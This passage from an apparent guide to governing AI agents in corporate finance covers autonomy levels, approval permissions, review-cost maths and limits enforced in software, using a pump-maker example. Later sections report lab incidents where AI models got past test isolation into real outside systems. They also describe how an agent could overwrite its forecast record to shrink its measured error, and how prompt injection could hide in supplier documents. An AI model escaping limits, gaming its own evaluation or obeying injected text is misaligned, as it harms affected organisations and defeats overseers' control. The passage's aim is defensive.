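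This is easier to use than the six scores, and it lets a company be cautious about credit decisions without delaying data collection. But three layers are coarse. "Human-in-the-loop" could describe an agent that asks before every change, or one that asks only when it judges a change important. Iscan also gives no evidence for which layer a given workflow belongs in.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by what is left for the user to do. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. Their five levels take their names from the user's role, and would look like this for a planner at the pump maker:

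- **Operator:** the planner runs the forecast and asks the agent for help with particular steps, such as a formula.
- **Collaborator:** the planner and the agent divide the work, and the planner can edit the agent's part or take it over.
- **Consultant:** the agent leads, and asks the planner for knowledge and preferences along the way.
- **Approver:** the agent contacts the planner only when it is stuck, or before actions that need a sign-off.
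- **Observer:** the agent does everything. The planner can read its activity log and press an emergency stop, but cannot change its course.

In the early-order example, an agent that treats the planner as a consultant might ask why the distributor ordered so much in April, which gives the planner a chance to supply the missing fact. If the planner is an approver, the agent presents a finished forecast, 3% higher, with a button to accept it. The planner is still involved but isn't asked about the order. Feng and colleagues recommend the approver level for work with many low-stakes decisions, and they list meaningless rubber-stamping as one of its unsolved problems.

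These levels do not match those of the planning scale. An agent that starts its own work but shares every step with a planner would be at level 4 on the FP&A Trends Group scale and level 2 on the scale from Feng and colleagues. Under governed autonomy, the top level of the planning scale, people still set the agent's limits and can override it, while an observer, the top level of the other scale, has only the emergency stop. A company that approves "level 5" on the planning scale and buys an agent graded level 5 on the other could lose control that it meant to keep.

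The two papers also disagree about whether anyone chooses an agent's level of autonomy. FP&A Trends Group says the level follows from the company's readiness and the design of its finance department. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before each action. Both can be right if readiness sets the maximum and the company then chooses a level below it. A highly ready company may still have good reasons to keep its agent at level 2.

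Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as an agent's capacity to carry out intentional actions and which depends partly on its tools. An agent that runs all day unattended but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has access to many systems but keeps asking for feedback is the reverse. Giving the pump maker's agent write-back permission would raise its agency without changing its autonomy level, so a committee that tracked only the level would miss the change. The terms are easy to confuse, because what FP&A Trends Group calls "agency levels" is closer to what Feng and colleagues call autonomy.

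As a remedy, they propose an autonomy certificate, issued by an outside body, that would set the highest level at which an agent may run with a particular set of tools in a particular environment. Adding a tool that could change a database would invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again. A finance department could adopt the same rule internally without waiting for a certifying body.

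The proposed test for assigning levels is less convincing. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent passes, and the least help it needed determines its level. But an agent that passes alone would get the top level even if its developer had designed it to ask permission at every step. The test therefore measures how much help an agent needs rather than how much freedom it has. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses the five levels to describe agents inside companies and requires stricter controls at higher levels.

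### Rating each stage separately

All these scales give an agent, or a whole workflow, one grade. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead divides a task into four stages and rates the automation of each from low to high: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can therefore do all of the analysis and none of the action, or the other way round.

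Suppose the pump maker removes its agent's permission to publish, so the agent can only write drafts. Treasury also has a simple program that puts spare cash on deposit. Scoring each stage from 1 to 5 makes the comparison easier, although Parasuraman and colleagues do not use such a score.

| Stage | Forecasting agent | Cash program |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | 5: gathers orders, stock and bank balances by itself | 1: a clerk types in the morning's bank balance |
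| Analysing it | 4: builds the forecast and scenarios with a model that an analyst chose | 1: the clerk works out how much cash is spare |
| Choosing an action | 2: drafts several options for the chief financial officer | 5: picks the bank and the length of the deposit |
| Carrying it out | 1: changes nothing outside its own draft | 5: sends the money |

Both systems average 3, although the forecasting agent writes drafts and the cash program can tie up $5 million for three months. The planning scale is even more misleading. It puts the forecasting agent at level 4 because the agent starts its own work, and the cash program at level 1 because a clerk has to run it each morning. A committee that gave more scrutiny to higher levels would spend its time on the drafts and approve the payments with little review. FP&A Trends Group separately advises companies to define what an agent may recommend,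 what it may approve and what needs a person's authorisation, but its level number does not include that information.

Stage ratings have a weakness too, because they depend on what counts as part of the system. In April, the agent alone would have scored low for carrying out actions, but the agent and the purchasing system together would have scored high. A committee needs to see the combined score.

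There is some experimental evidence about which stage matters most. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students direct aircraft in a simulator. For half, the software highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the students judged which would come too close and stepped in. For the other half, the software moved the aircraft apart by itself. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts. The students who had been making the judgements themselves resolved the missed ones faster than those whose software had been acting for them.

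The meta-analysis behind the hypothesis pooled 18 earlier experiments. In general, more automation improved routine performance but left people worse at taking over when it failed. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. This supports the idea of a threshold, but at a different point from the one on the planning scale. An agent may cross it by recommending one particular budget cut, even if a person has to approve the cut, but does not necessarily cross it by starting its own analysis.

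Directing aircraft is very different from revising a budget. A missed conflict in the simulator set off an alarm within minutes, while the pump maker's false growth stayed hidden until July. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with fellow researcher Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want research to move out of artificial settings. Stage ratings are therefore useful for describing what an agent does, but they are a weak basis for predicting when its supervisors will miss a mistake.

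## Deciding which actions need human approval

The readiness score capped the pump maker's agent at level 2, or at level 3 once every forecast assumption has an owner. A planner cannot tell from either level whether the agent may save a new scenario or move $6,000 from the travel budget to training. For that, the company has to list every action the agent's access allows and assign each action one of three permissions. "Act within a limit" means the agent may finish the action alone, up to a stated amount or scope. "Propose only" means a named person must approve the action first. "Forbidden" means the agent may not even prepare the action for approval.

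*Agentic AI Will Transform Finance*, from the research firm Gartner, recommends that the people who run each process list the actions that need human approval, based on compliance risk and potential financial harm. In *Regulators Across the Globe Aligning on AI Policy*, the finance adviser Hopper suggests a quick first test of whether the agent collects or decides. One of his clients has an agent that combines the accounts of more than a dozen entities into a workbook, where he can spot a wrong number on opening it. For payments, an agent may match the invoice to the order and prepare the transfer, but a person releases it. The test works well for those two jobs but badly for a forecast. In April, the pump maker's agent only collected and calculated, but it still triggered the steel purchase.

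The longer 2026 edition of Singapore's guidance, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, has more detailed questions, including whether the agent can change data or only read it, whether it reaches outside systems, and how easily someone can undo its actions. For example, an email to a customer is much harder to undo than a wrongly scheduled meeting. The pump maker also considers how large the loss could be, how soon the harm would occur, and whether the agent lacks context that a person has.

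| Action | Permission | Limit or approver | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh data | Act within a limit | Approved sources, read-only | Staff can repeat a bad refresh, and nothing changes outside the agent's own table |
| Change a model assumption | Propose only | The assumption's owner | One wrong growth rate affects all six quarters, and the explanation for an order may be in an email the agent never sees |
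| Create a scenario | Act within a limit | Drafts that only planners can open | Deleting a draft costs nothing |
| Publish a forecast | Propose only | Head of FP&A | Purchasing, staffing, treasury and credit systems act on it immediately |
| Move budget between departments | Act within a limit | $6,000 a move and $60,000 in any 30 days | The sums are small, and a controller can reverse a move until the department spends the money |
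| Transfer cash | Propose only | Treasurer | A payment can leave in seconds and may never come back |
| Release guidance | Forbidden | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Investors act on it at once, and the executives answer for it |

Whether the agent may publish a forecast on its own depends on the systems that use the forecast. If a buyer had to confirm every large purchase order, a published forecast would commit much less money, and the company could let the agent publish small changes again. A draft scenario is harmless, but creating one would need stricter permission if someone connected the scenario folder to the purchasing system.

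"Transfer cash" is too broad for one row because it covers both transfers between the company's own accounts, which can be reversed the next day, and three-month deposits, which can't. PYMNTS's *Why CFOs Are Letting AI Agents Touch Their Cash* describes treasury systems that move balances above a set level into short-term, low-risk investments and send larger transfers to a person. Hopper would also automate routine transfers between a company's own accounts, but he would use AI only for decision support in cash forecasting, where errors are rare but could threaten a company's survival. An automatic transfer based on this morning's bank balance fits both approaches, but an automatic deposit based on a 13-week forecast conflicts with Hopper's. The pump maker should therefore keep deposits as propose only, even if it relaxes the rule for transfers between its own accounts.

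The table needs an eighth row for changes to the table itself, because an agent that can raise its own limit is not effectively bound by it. *Finance’s Synthetic Revolution* (McLeod, 2026) lists changing approval rules among the "danger actions" that need hard controls, along with releasing payments, changing bank details and posting entries to the accounts.

### Rules that companies have published

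IMDA's guidance includes case studies from companies that have written such rules. The closest to the pump maker's table comes from Dayos, which sells automation software and uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent finds the cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. This group includes changes to the chart of accounts, the list of categories in which a company records its transactions. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

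Dayos's question about realistic review is ambiguous. If nobody can review a task properly, that could be a reason to automate it fully or to keep the agent away from it. The choice has to depend on how severe an error would be.

Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on where clients' wealth came from. The agents have "no decision authority" and run only when a predefined workflow starts them, so the process is propose only. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, lets a payroll agent pay salaries up to a ceiling. The human resources director sets the ceiling before each monthly run at base salaries plus a margin. A ceiling based on the expected amount is much tighter than a fixed limit large enough for the company's most expensive month. The pump maker could do the same for tax payments or rent.

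In Tencent's coding assistant, a user's approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a particular command can be permanent within a project. Finance departments should prefer approvals that expire, since a permanent approval amounts to changing the table. All these case studies come from the companies themselves. They show what careful rules look like, but not how many errors the rules prevented.

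### When a review is worth its cost

The $6,000 limit on budget moves comes from comparing the cost of a review with the loss it would prevent. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is wrong, *q* the chance that a reviewer catches the error, *L* the loss avoided by catching it, and *r* the cost of the review, including delay. Without a review, the company loses *p* × *L* on average. With one, it pays *r* every time and still loses *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* through errors the reviewer misses. The review is cheaper when

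*r* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* × *q* × *L* > *r*.

Suppose 4% of the agent's proposed budget moves are wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors. A review takes 45 minutes at $120 an hour, or $90, and the delay costs another $60. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, also calculates the cost of reviewers' work as time multiplied by an hourly rate. Review breaks even when an uncaught error would cost $150 ÷ (0.04 × 0.6), or $6,250. The pump maker rounds this down to $6,000.

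*L* is a loss, not the size of a transaction. The pump maker treats the two as equal because it cautiously assumes that a department will waste all the money it receives by mistake. If the department would waste only a tenth, the company could let transfers of up to $62,500 go through without review. For a forecast, using transaction size would understate the possible loss, because publishing a forecast moves no money but can cause a loss of millions.

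Delay can also cost more than the reviewer's time. Leaving $5 million idle for one day at 4% interest costs about $550. With $90 of staff time, the review costs $640, and the break-even loss rises to nearly $27,000. A wrong deposit could easily cost more than that, so it still makes sense to require approval, but the cost of delay is a good reason to have a second treasurer available when the first is on holiday.

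Manufacturers have used a simpler version of this calculation for decades. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the quality expert W. Edwards Deming's rule that a company should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is higher than the cost of inspecting one divided by the cost of repairing the damage from a bad one. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a faulty one, so testing made sense only if more than 1% were faulty. Only 0.015% were, yet the company tested them all and wasted nearly $18 per television. In a department store, only 0.1% of transactions contained mistakes, but a check cost $0.25 and a mistake cost $500, so the store should have checked every transaction.

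Deming's rule assumes that inspection finds every fault, so it has no equivalent of *q*. It also requires a stable defect rate, and a company that stops full inspection must still sample enough parts to check that the rate has not changed. An agent's error rate is probably less stable than a good supplier's. It can change when a vendor updates the model, or when the pump maker announces a price rise and distributors start ordering early.

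### Research on when a machine should ask

Computer scientists have studied a similar choice since the 1950s. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces it to Chow's work in 1957 and 1970 on classifiers that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty doesn't account for the accuracy of the person who answers instead, so in 2018 researchers proposed "learning to defer", which also counts the expert's mistakes. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag train a system to compare, for each case, the penalty for its own prediction with the penalty for the expert's.

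*Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models. If a person's review costs *r* and an error costs *L*, the agent should ask for a review whenever its confidence is below 1 − *r*/*L*. For a $150 review and a possible $10,000 loss, it should act alone only if it is at least 98.5% sure. This is more precise than using one error rate for all proposals, because it can send an odd case to a reviewer without also sending the routine ones. But the rule works only if the agent's confidence matches how often it is right, and the paper proves that the expected cost rises as the two diverge. The pump maker's agent might well have been 99% sure about April's growth, since the data was complete and correct. A company should therefore use the agent's confidence only to add reviews to those the table requires.

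A finance team may also lack the time to review every proposal that warrants it. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that the team should then consider how easily a reviewer can fix an error as well as how likely the error is. They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, with capacity to review 144. Whether they ranked answers by risk alone or by review value, which accounts for both factors, almost all of the 144 selected were wrong. But the available evidence could fix about 43 of the errors selected by risk and about 102 of those selected by review value.

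Despite the improvement, ranking by review value left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because they were often hard to fix. In one run that the paper breaks down by error type, it missed all 60 answers that extended a finding beyond what the evidence covered. The pump maker's agent made this kind of mistake when it applied April's orders to the next six quarters. No human reviewers took part, and the researchers assigned the ease-of-repair scores themselves, so the experiment is weak evidence about real finance teams. The method looks sensible for commentary full of small numerical errors but risky for forecasts.

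Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Should Humans Step In?* that people should examine the parts of a decision where human judgements vary in ways the AI does not pick up, provided the variation affects the outcome. If an AI is always 10% too optimistic, a fixed adjustment can correct the error without human review. Using up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, they predicted reviewers' overall scores from AI assessments and human views on three of ten aspects, such as originality. The predictions were nearly as accurate as those using human views on all ten. A language model had extracted the human views from existing reviews, which probably made the results look better than they would be in practice.

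For the pump maker, this supports asking an analyst about the distributor's order instead of having the analyst recheck every line of the forecast.

### What the formula leaves out

The 4% error rate is an estimate. If the pump maker found 4 mistakes in 100 past moves, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.6% to 9.8%, which puts the break-even loss between about $2,500 and $16,000. The company should choose a limit towards the lower end until it has more data.

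If the agent has made 50 moves without an error, estimating its error rate as zero would mean never reviewing any move, however large. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, avoids this problem in manufacturing by using a formula from the mathematician Laplace. After *n* good results in a row, the formula estimates the chance that the next is good as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For the agent, this gives a 1 in 52 chance of an error and a break-even loss of $13,000. Baudin also points out that the cost of accepting a defect is hard to assess because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. The cost of a forecast that misleads the board is hard to assess for the same reason.

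For rare, large losses, the company needs a fixed cap on what an agent can risk without human approval, whatever the formula gives. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a transfer that loses $2 million. With a 60% chance of catching the error, a review would save an expected $120, less than its $150 cost. But a $2 million loss could leave the company short of cash, and the treasurer could lose their job. The probability is also close to a guess, since nobody has watched the agent make enough transfers to measure it. The pump maker should set the cap at the largest loss it could absorb without changing its plans, and have a person review any action that could lose more.

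### Limits on the total

The formula also treats each action separately. Two hundred unreviewed budget moves of $6,000 each add up to $1.2 million. If their errors are unrelated, about eight are wrong and the company loses $48,000. Reviewing all 200 would cost $30,000 and prevent $28,800 of that loss, so skipping the reviews is still slightly cheaper.

But the errors may share a cause. If the agent makes all 200 moves because it believes sales are growing by 3%, they are probably all right or all wrong. The average loss is still $48,000, but it now comes from a 4% chance of losing $1.2 million. A single review of the growth assumption is also worth far more, because it covers every move. At the same 60% catch rate, it would save $28,800 on average and might cost a few hundred dollars. A cumulative limit ensures that someone does that review. After ten moves of $6,000, the pump maker's agent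 has reached its $60,000 limit and must stop until a controller has reviewed them together.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example. An agent may spend up to $100 on one purchase and $250 in a day, and it makes three purchases of $90. Each is within the first limit, but the total of $270 exceeds the second, and a control that checks each purchase separately cannot detect this. The paper also describes an insurer that must refer any customer with past losses above $250,000 to a manager. The system checks the losses when they stand at $210,000. A later document adds $75,000, which takes the total over the limit, but nothing checks it again.

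The pump maker's old 5% publishing rule had the same flaw, because the agent measured each change from the last published forecast. Three increases of 4% would have raised the forecast by 12.5% without anyone approving it. If the company allows small changes again, it should measure them from the last forecast that a person approved.

Separate limits for each agent can fail when many agents respond to the same event. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents, each with a $50,000 limit per order, at a company with a daily risk limit of $250,000. A supplier's price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy immediately. Every order was within its own limit, but the company exceeded its daily limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. Checking a shared running total before each order kept the company within its limit in every run. An automatic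 stop that waited for losses to appear was less effective, and the company reached 2.2 times its limit when the information arrived late.

Under the shared total, all the routine orders before the alert went through, but only 14% of those in the rush did, and some of the rejected orders may have been good. With ten agents, the individual limits were enough. The size of the overrun depends on the simulation's numbers, so it isn't a forecast for real companies, but its cause applies to any group of agents that use the same data. The simulation also shows that the shared total works only as well as the estimate it uses of how much money the company could recover from each order.

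The period a limit covers also matters. If the $60,000 limit reset on the first of each month, the agent could move $60,000 on 31 May and another $60,000 the next day. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for payments by agents, uses rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals instead. It also counts pending requests, so two agents cannot both claim the last $6,000 of a limit.

### Tiers of review and a page for each agent

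Hopper sorts actions into three tiers of review. Routine, low-value transfers go through and someone checks a sample afterwards, medium-risk items get "dual review", and a person reviews every material item. He leaves the thresholds to the chief financial officer and does not say who carries out a dual review. Read literally, the tiers require two reviewers for a medium-risk item but possibly only one for a material item. To avoid this, the pump maker could have two people review budget moves above $6,000 and also require the chief financial officer's approval above $100,000.

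Checking a sample of the agent's actions afterwards takes little time, but small samples often miss errors. If the agent makes 40 budget moves in a month with a 4% error rate and a controller checks ten, there is about a two-in-three chance that the sample contains no errors. The controller should therefore combine several months of results before concluding that the agent has improved. Sampling also can't prevent irreversible mistakes, so it suits budget moves much better than payments.

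Hopper says Singapore's central bank has drawn the same boundary, but the framework he cites, SAFR, is only a proposal for financial firms. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes in *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. Under SAFR, according to Fintech News Singapore, a proposed action can be executed, rejected, sent to a person, or allowed to proceed with a flag for monitoring. The last option is a useful addition to the three tiers. The pump maker could flag budget moves that are within the limit but unusual, and the controller could check those first instead of relying on a random sample.

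These decisions have to be written down where people will find them. McLeod, a former chief audit risk officer, proposes a Finance Agent Register with one page per agent. The page for the pump maker's forecasting agent might read:

- **Purpose:** keep the 13-week cash forecast and the six-quarter rolling forecast up to date.
- **Owner:** the head of FP&A.
- **Access:** reads orders, invoices, stock, payroll and bank balances; writes to draft forecasts and departmental budgets.
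- **May decide:** when to refresh data, which draft scenarios to create, and budget moves within the limits.
- **May only recommend:** changes to assumptions, published forecasts and cash transfers.
- **Limits:** $6,000 a move and $60,000 in any 30 days, shared with every other agent that can move budget.
- **If it fails:** the last approved forecast stays in use, and a planner updates it by hand.

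McLeod's list covers all of these headings. The pump maker should add its list of the systems that use the agent's output, naming the person responsible for each. It should also state what happens when an approver does not respond. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default, so the cash would stay where it is if the treasurer did not reply.

The register also helps prevent what McLeod calls authority drift, in which an agent gradually takes on part of a manager's job that nobody decided to give it. The agent starts by preparing accounting entries, then posts the small ones, and then someone raises the threshold. Each increase may look reasonable by itself. If the register records every old limit, the date it changed, who approved the change and why, a reader can see, for example, that the limit on budget moves has risen from $6,000 to $40,000 in a year. When the agent needs to exceed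 its limit for a good reason, such as a reorganisation, the controller should record a one-off exception and leave the limit unchanged.

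## Enforcing the limits in planning software

The pump maker's register lets its forecasting agent recommend a forecast for publication but not publish one. If the agent signs in with the account of an analyst who has the right to publish, the planning software will let the agent publish too, because it checks only the account's rights. Copying the register's rule into the agent's instructions, the text that the underlying language model receives before every task, doesn't change what the software will accept.

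A language model usually follows instructions, but it can misread one, lose track of it during a long task, or give more weight to a competing one, such as an instruction to keep the forecast current. If the agent's account doesn't have permission to publish, the software blocks publication in all of these cases.

Fortune (2026) describes the same gap in online shopping. A shopping agent told to search but not buy may still hold a valid access token, the digital credential sent with its requests. The retailer's system accepts the token and completes the sale because the restriction exists only at the company that provides the agent.

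### What happened at the AI laboratories in 2026

Two AI developers have had trouble with limits of this kind while testing their models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. *Why AI agents go rogue* (Alexis, 2026) discusses the incidents for finance chiefs on the news site CFO Dive. Navrina Singh, who runs the AI governance company Credo AI, told Alexis that a company cannot assume an agent will behave as intended just because it has received instructions or passed an initial safety test. The developers' own accounts describe quite different failures.

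Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which the company's models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open without either company knowing. One older model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment.

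Sometimes an agent's instructions describe a limit that everyone believes is enforced, but nobody has built it into the system. Finance departments are more likely to encounter this failure than an agent deliberately breaking out of its limits. The pump maker can check for it by signing in as the agent and trying to publish a forecast in a test copy of the software, before launch and after every update.

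OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models worked around technical controls in July. They got past the isolation of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

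A finance agent can be given a task it cannot complete, such as reconciling two sets of accounts when a subsidiary has not sent its figures. It needs a permitted way to report this, and its owner should not count the report as a failure. Alexis lists the lack of a safe way to stop among the conditions that make an agent more likely to exceed its limits.

An agent can exceed its authority without bypassing any technical barrier. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, reports that in 10 of the UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The test environment already allowed them to do more than the testers intended, so they did not have to escape it.

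A forecasting agent isn't asked to hack anything, and it normally runs with its provider's standard safeguards. Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, accepts that the laboratory incidents may not apply broadly to ordinary businesses, but the security executives in the article warn against relying on a provider's safeguards alone. Milder incidents seem to be common. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the research firm EMA, though an agent can act "out of scope" by opening the wrong folder as well as by paying the wrong supplier.

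### Building the limits into the software

PYMNTS's *CFOs Turn to AI Harnesses as Agentic Capabilities Scale* uses the word "harness" for the software around a model that controls what it can reach, blocks unauthorised payments and sends some decisions to a person. The pump maker's harness starts with a separate identity for each agent. If an agent used an analyst's account, the records would show the analyst publishing the agent's forecasts, and the company could not shut out the agent without shutting out the analyst. Microsoft says a preview feature in its accounting software, Business Central, models agents as users, each with its own sets of permissions. It recommends granting each agent only the permissions its job requires.

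The agent then gets read-only access to its source data, so it cannot change an order to fit its forecast. Read-only access does not protect confidential information, though, and a salary the agent can read may appear in commentary for the whole executive committee. The pump maker therefore gives the agent payroll totals by department.

Each forecast needs two versions, a draft that the agent can change and an approved version that it can't. The purchasing, staffing, treasury and customer credit systems use only the approved version. This separation fails if one of those systems fetches the latest version instead, or if the agent can edit the field that marks a version as approved.

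The head of FP&A signs in and approves the draft to publish it. The software should freeze the draft when the agent submits it and cancel the approval if any figure changes afterwards. Otherwise the head of FP&A could approve quarterly revenue of $200 million and publish $206 million. The agent must also be unable to complete the approval itself, so an emailed approval link is a poor method if the agent can open the approver's mailbox.

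A small conventional program between the agent and the budget should enforce spending limits. The program adds up the agent's recent moves and rejects any that would push the total over the 30-day limit. A language model that kept its own count might add wrongly or restart from zero in a new session. The agent's account cannot change the limit or the running total. Gutierrez (2026), in *AI Agents Are Spending. Are CFOs in Control?*, warns that financial controls are struggling to keep up with agents that make spending decisions in real time. The program's simple addition is fast enough to keep up, but it does not check whether a budget move makes sense.

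The harness logs every request, including those it refuses. Several refusals in a row can be an early sign that the agent's instructions require something its permissions don't allow.

### What agents in planning products can change today

Workday's Planning Agent is one of the more cautious designs. Workday says that, in its Analyst role, the agent works on a report the user has open, exploring the data and suggesting why results differ from the plan. Neither skill changes the plan. Workday's planning software also has separate user permissions for opening a sheet, editing it and submitting changes from an outside source, which Workday calls write-back, so a company can allow one without the others.

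Oracle offers agents with very different powers. According to an Oracle data sheet (2026), its Planning Agent detects large variances, looks for causes and generates scenarios, while planners adjust the assumptions and commit to action. Companies can also build their own agents. Oracle's *Fusion AI Agents Integration for Cloud EPM* describes templates for agents that retrieve planning data and trigger actions through the software's programming interface. Customers have to adapt these templates to their own processes, as Oracle's *How to Use EPM Assistants with AI Agent Studio* explains, so what these agents can do depends largely on how the customer builds them.

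Another Oracle agent, the Planning Cycle Assistant, works in a way close to the pump maker's "propose only" permission. According to Oracle's *AI Agent*, users can use the assistant to update decision items in reviews of financial, demand and supply plans and submit them for executive approval.

Pigment offers an Analyst Agent and a Modeler Agent. A customer can request the first without the second, which suits a company that wants analysis but no automated changes to its planning model. Outside AI systems can also reach Pigment's features and data through its MCP Server, so restricting Pigment's own agents does not block all AI access.

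Administrators should check the settings in their own workspace as well as the manual. In one version of its setup instructions, Pigment tells customers to ask its support team to activate the AI features. In another, it says the features are active by default unless the organisation has opted out.

### Keeping configuration apart from approval

The reliability of permissions depends on who can change them. COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, has a widely used framework for internal control. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) recommends that companies separate the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its outputs. Configuration includes prompts (the instructions to the model), thresholds and connections to data. It also recommends that companies approve changes to these settings,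 keep earlier versions and be able to restore them.

The pump maker's head of FP&A owns the agent and approves its forecasts. If the head also controlled the agent's settings, pressure to reach the chief executive's target could lead them to raise the growth assumption and then approve the agent's higher forecast as if it were independent. The company therefore gives the settings to a finance systems manager who cannot approve forecasts. Software can support this split. For example, Oracle has administrators of its financial software create a specific job role for people who configure agents.

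In COSO's example of a reconciliation agent, which matches records and posts the results, several people must approve any change to the confidence threshold above which the agent posts without review. Staff then check a sample of its work. The pump maker could use the same procedure for its $6,000 limit.

The agent also must not control the standard the company uses to judge its forecasts. In another COSO example, a company retrains a forecasting model or restores an earlier version if its error exceeds a set tolerance in two consecutive periods. Suppose the pump maker's tolerance is 3%. Its agent forecast third-quarter revenue of $206 million and the company earned $194 million, an error of about 6%, which should count as the first of the two misses.

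An agent that can edit the stored forecast could replace $206 million with $196 million in late September, when the shortfall is already obvious. The recorded error would fall to 1% and would no longer count as a miss. Raising the tolerance to 7% would have a similar effect. The agent might do this without intending to deceive anyone, since an agent whose job is to keep the forecast current might routinely overwrite the old figure.

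To prevent this, the pump maker keeps a locked copy of every published forecast, with its date and assumptions. A September update becomes a new version, and a separate program compares each version with actual revenue. The agent can suggest leaving a one-off order out of the comparison, but the controller decides.

Having a second agent review the first agent's work does not necessarily separate their duties. Uniqus' *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a consultancy's proposal, lists assumptions behind finance controls, including that roles can enforce the segregation of duties. But two agents with different roles may use the same model and data, so both could treat the distributor's order as growth. COSO suggests comparing the outputs of independent models. This can expose a model's error, but it won't supply information missing from both models.

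### What the four guardrails miss

FP&A Trends Group recommends four guardrails for agents that start work without waiting for a person: reversibility, anomaly alerts, independent checks and a named override. All four are sensible, but they probably would not have stopped the distributor's early order.

Reversibility means that someone can undo an action within a defined period before it takes effect. This helps only with mistakes that people can find before the period ends. If the pump maker had held each forecast for 48 hours before sending it to purchasing, a planner who noticed the false growth the next day could have withdrawn the forecast at no cost. But nobody noticed until July, and by then restoring the old forecast would not have cancelled the steel orders.

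Anomaly alerts send unusual results to a person for immediate review, so they miss errors that look normal, such as a mistaken revenue growth figure of 3%. Alerts for changes in a pattern may work better. In one of COSO's case examples, a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, and an AI system that estimated expenses from past invoices failed to record that month's cost. The accounting team then added an alert for changes in billing patterns. A similar alert at the pump maker would compare the distributor's April order with its usual April order. However, the accounting team knew which pattern to watch only after the mistake.

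Someone also has to understand the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious agent activity on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems about two weeks later. OpenAI adds that an internal team had seen some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise the activity was significant.

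Under the independent-checks guardrail, someone who did not help create the planning model periodically reviews its logic. The review can uncover a wrong formula or an outdated assumption, but the pump maker's model processed the early order as designed. With quarterly reviews, a vendor's update could also change the results up to three months before anyone checks the model again. COSO's advice to reassess the risk before a significant change takes effect would partly close that gap.

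The named override gives one person the authority to halt the system at any time, but it does not help if that person has no reason to suspect a problem. A deputy needs the same authority when the named person is away. The stop has to remove the agent's access, since a message telling it to stop is only another instruction. Even then, suppliers still have the orders they have already received.

People may also hesitate to halt the forecast. FP&A Trends Group cites a 2023 EY survey in which only 32% of chief financial officers said they always speak up when they disagree with the consensus. Halting the forecast the day before a board meeting could be just as uncomfortable. The pump maker should agree in advance on some conditions that require a halt, so that the decision does not depend entirely on one person's willingness to act.

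### Hidden instructions and borrowed authority

A forecasting agent may read order notes, suppliers' emails and contracts that people outside the company have written. The language model receives that text together with its instructions and may not reliably distinguish the two, so someone could hide a command in a document, an attack known as prompt injection. A supplier's price list might contain a command to treat next quarter's demand as certain, which would lead the pump maker to order more parts. COSO warns that such attacks can expose sensitive data or hijack a process, and wants companies to consider crafted prompts when they assess the risk of fraud.

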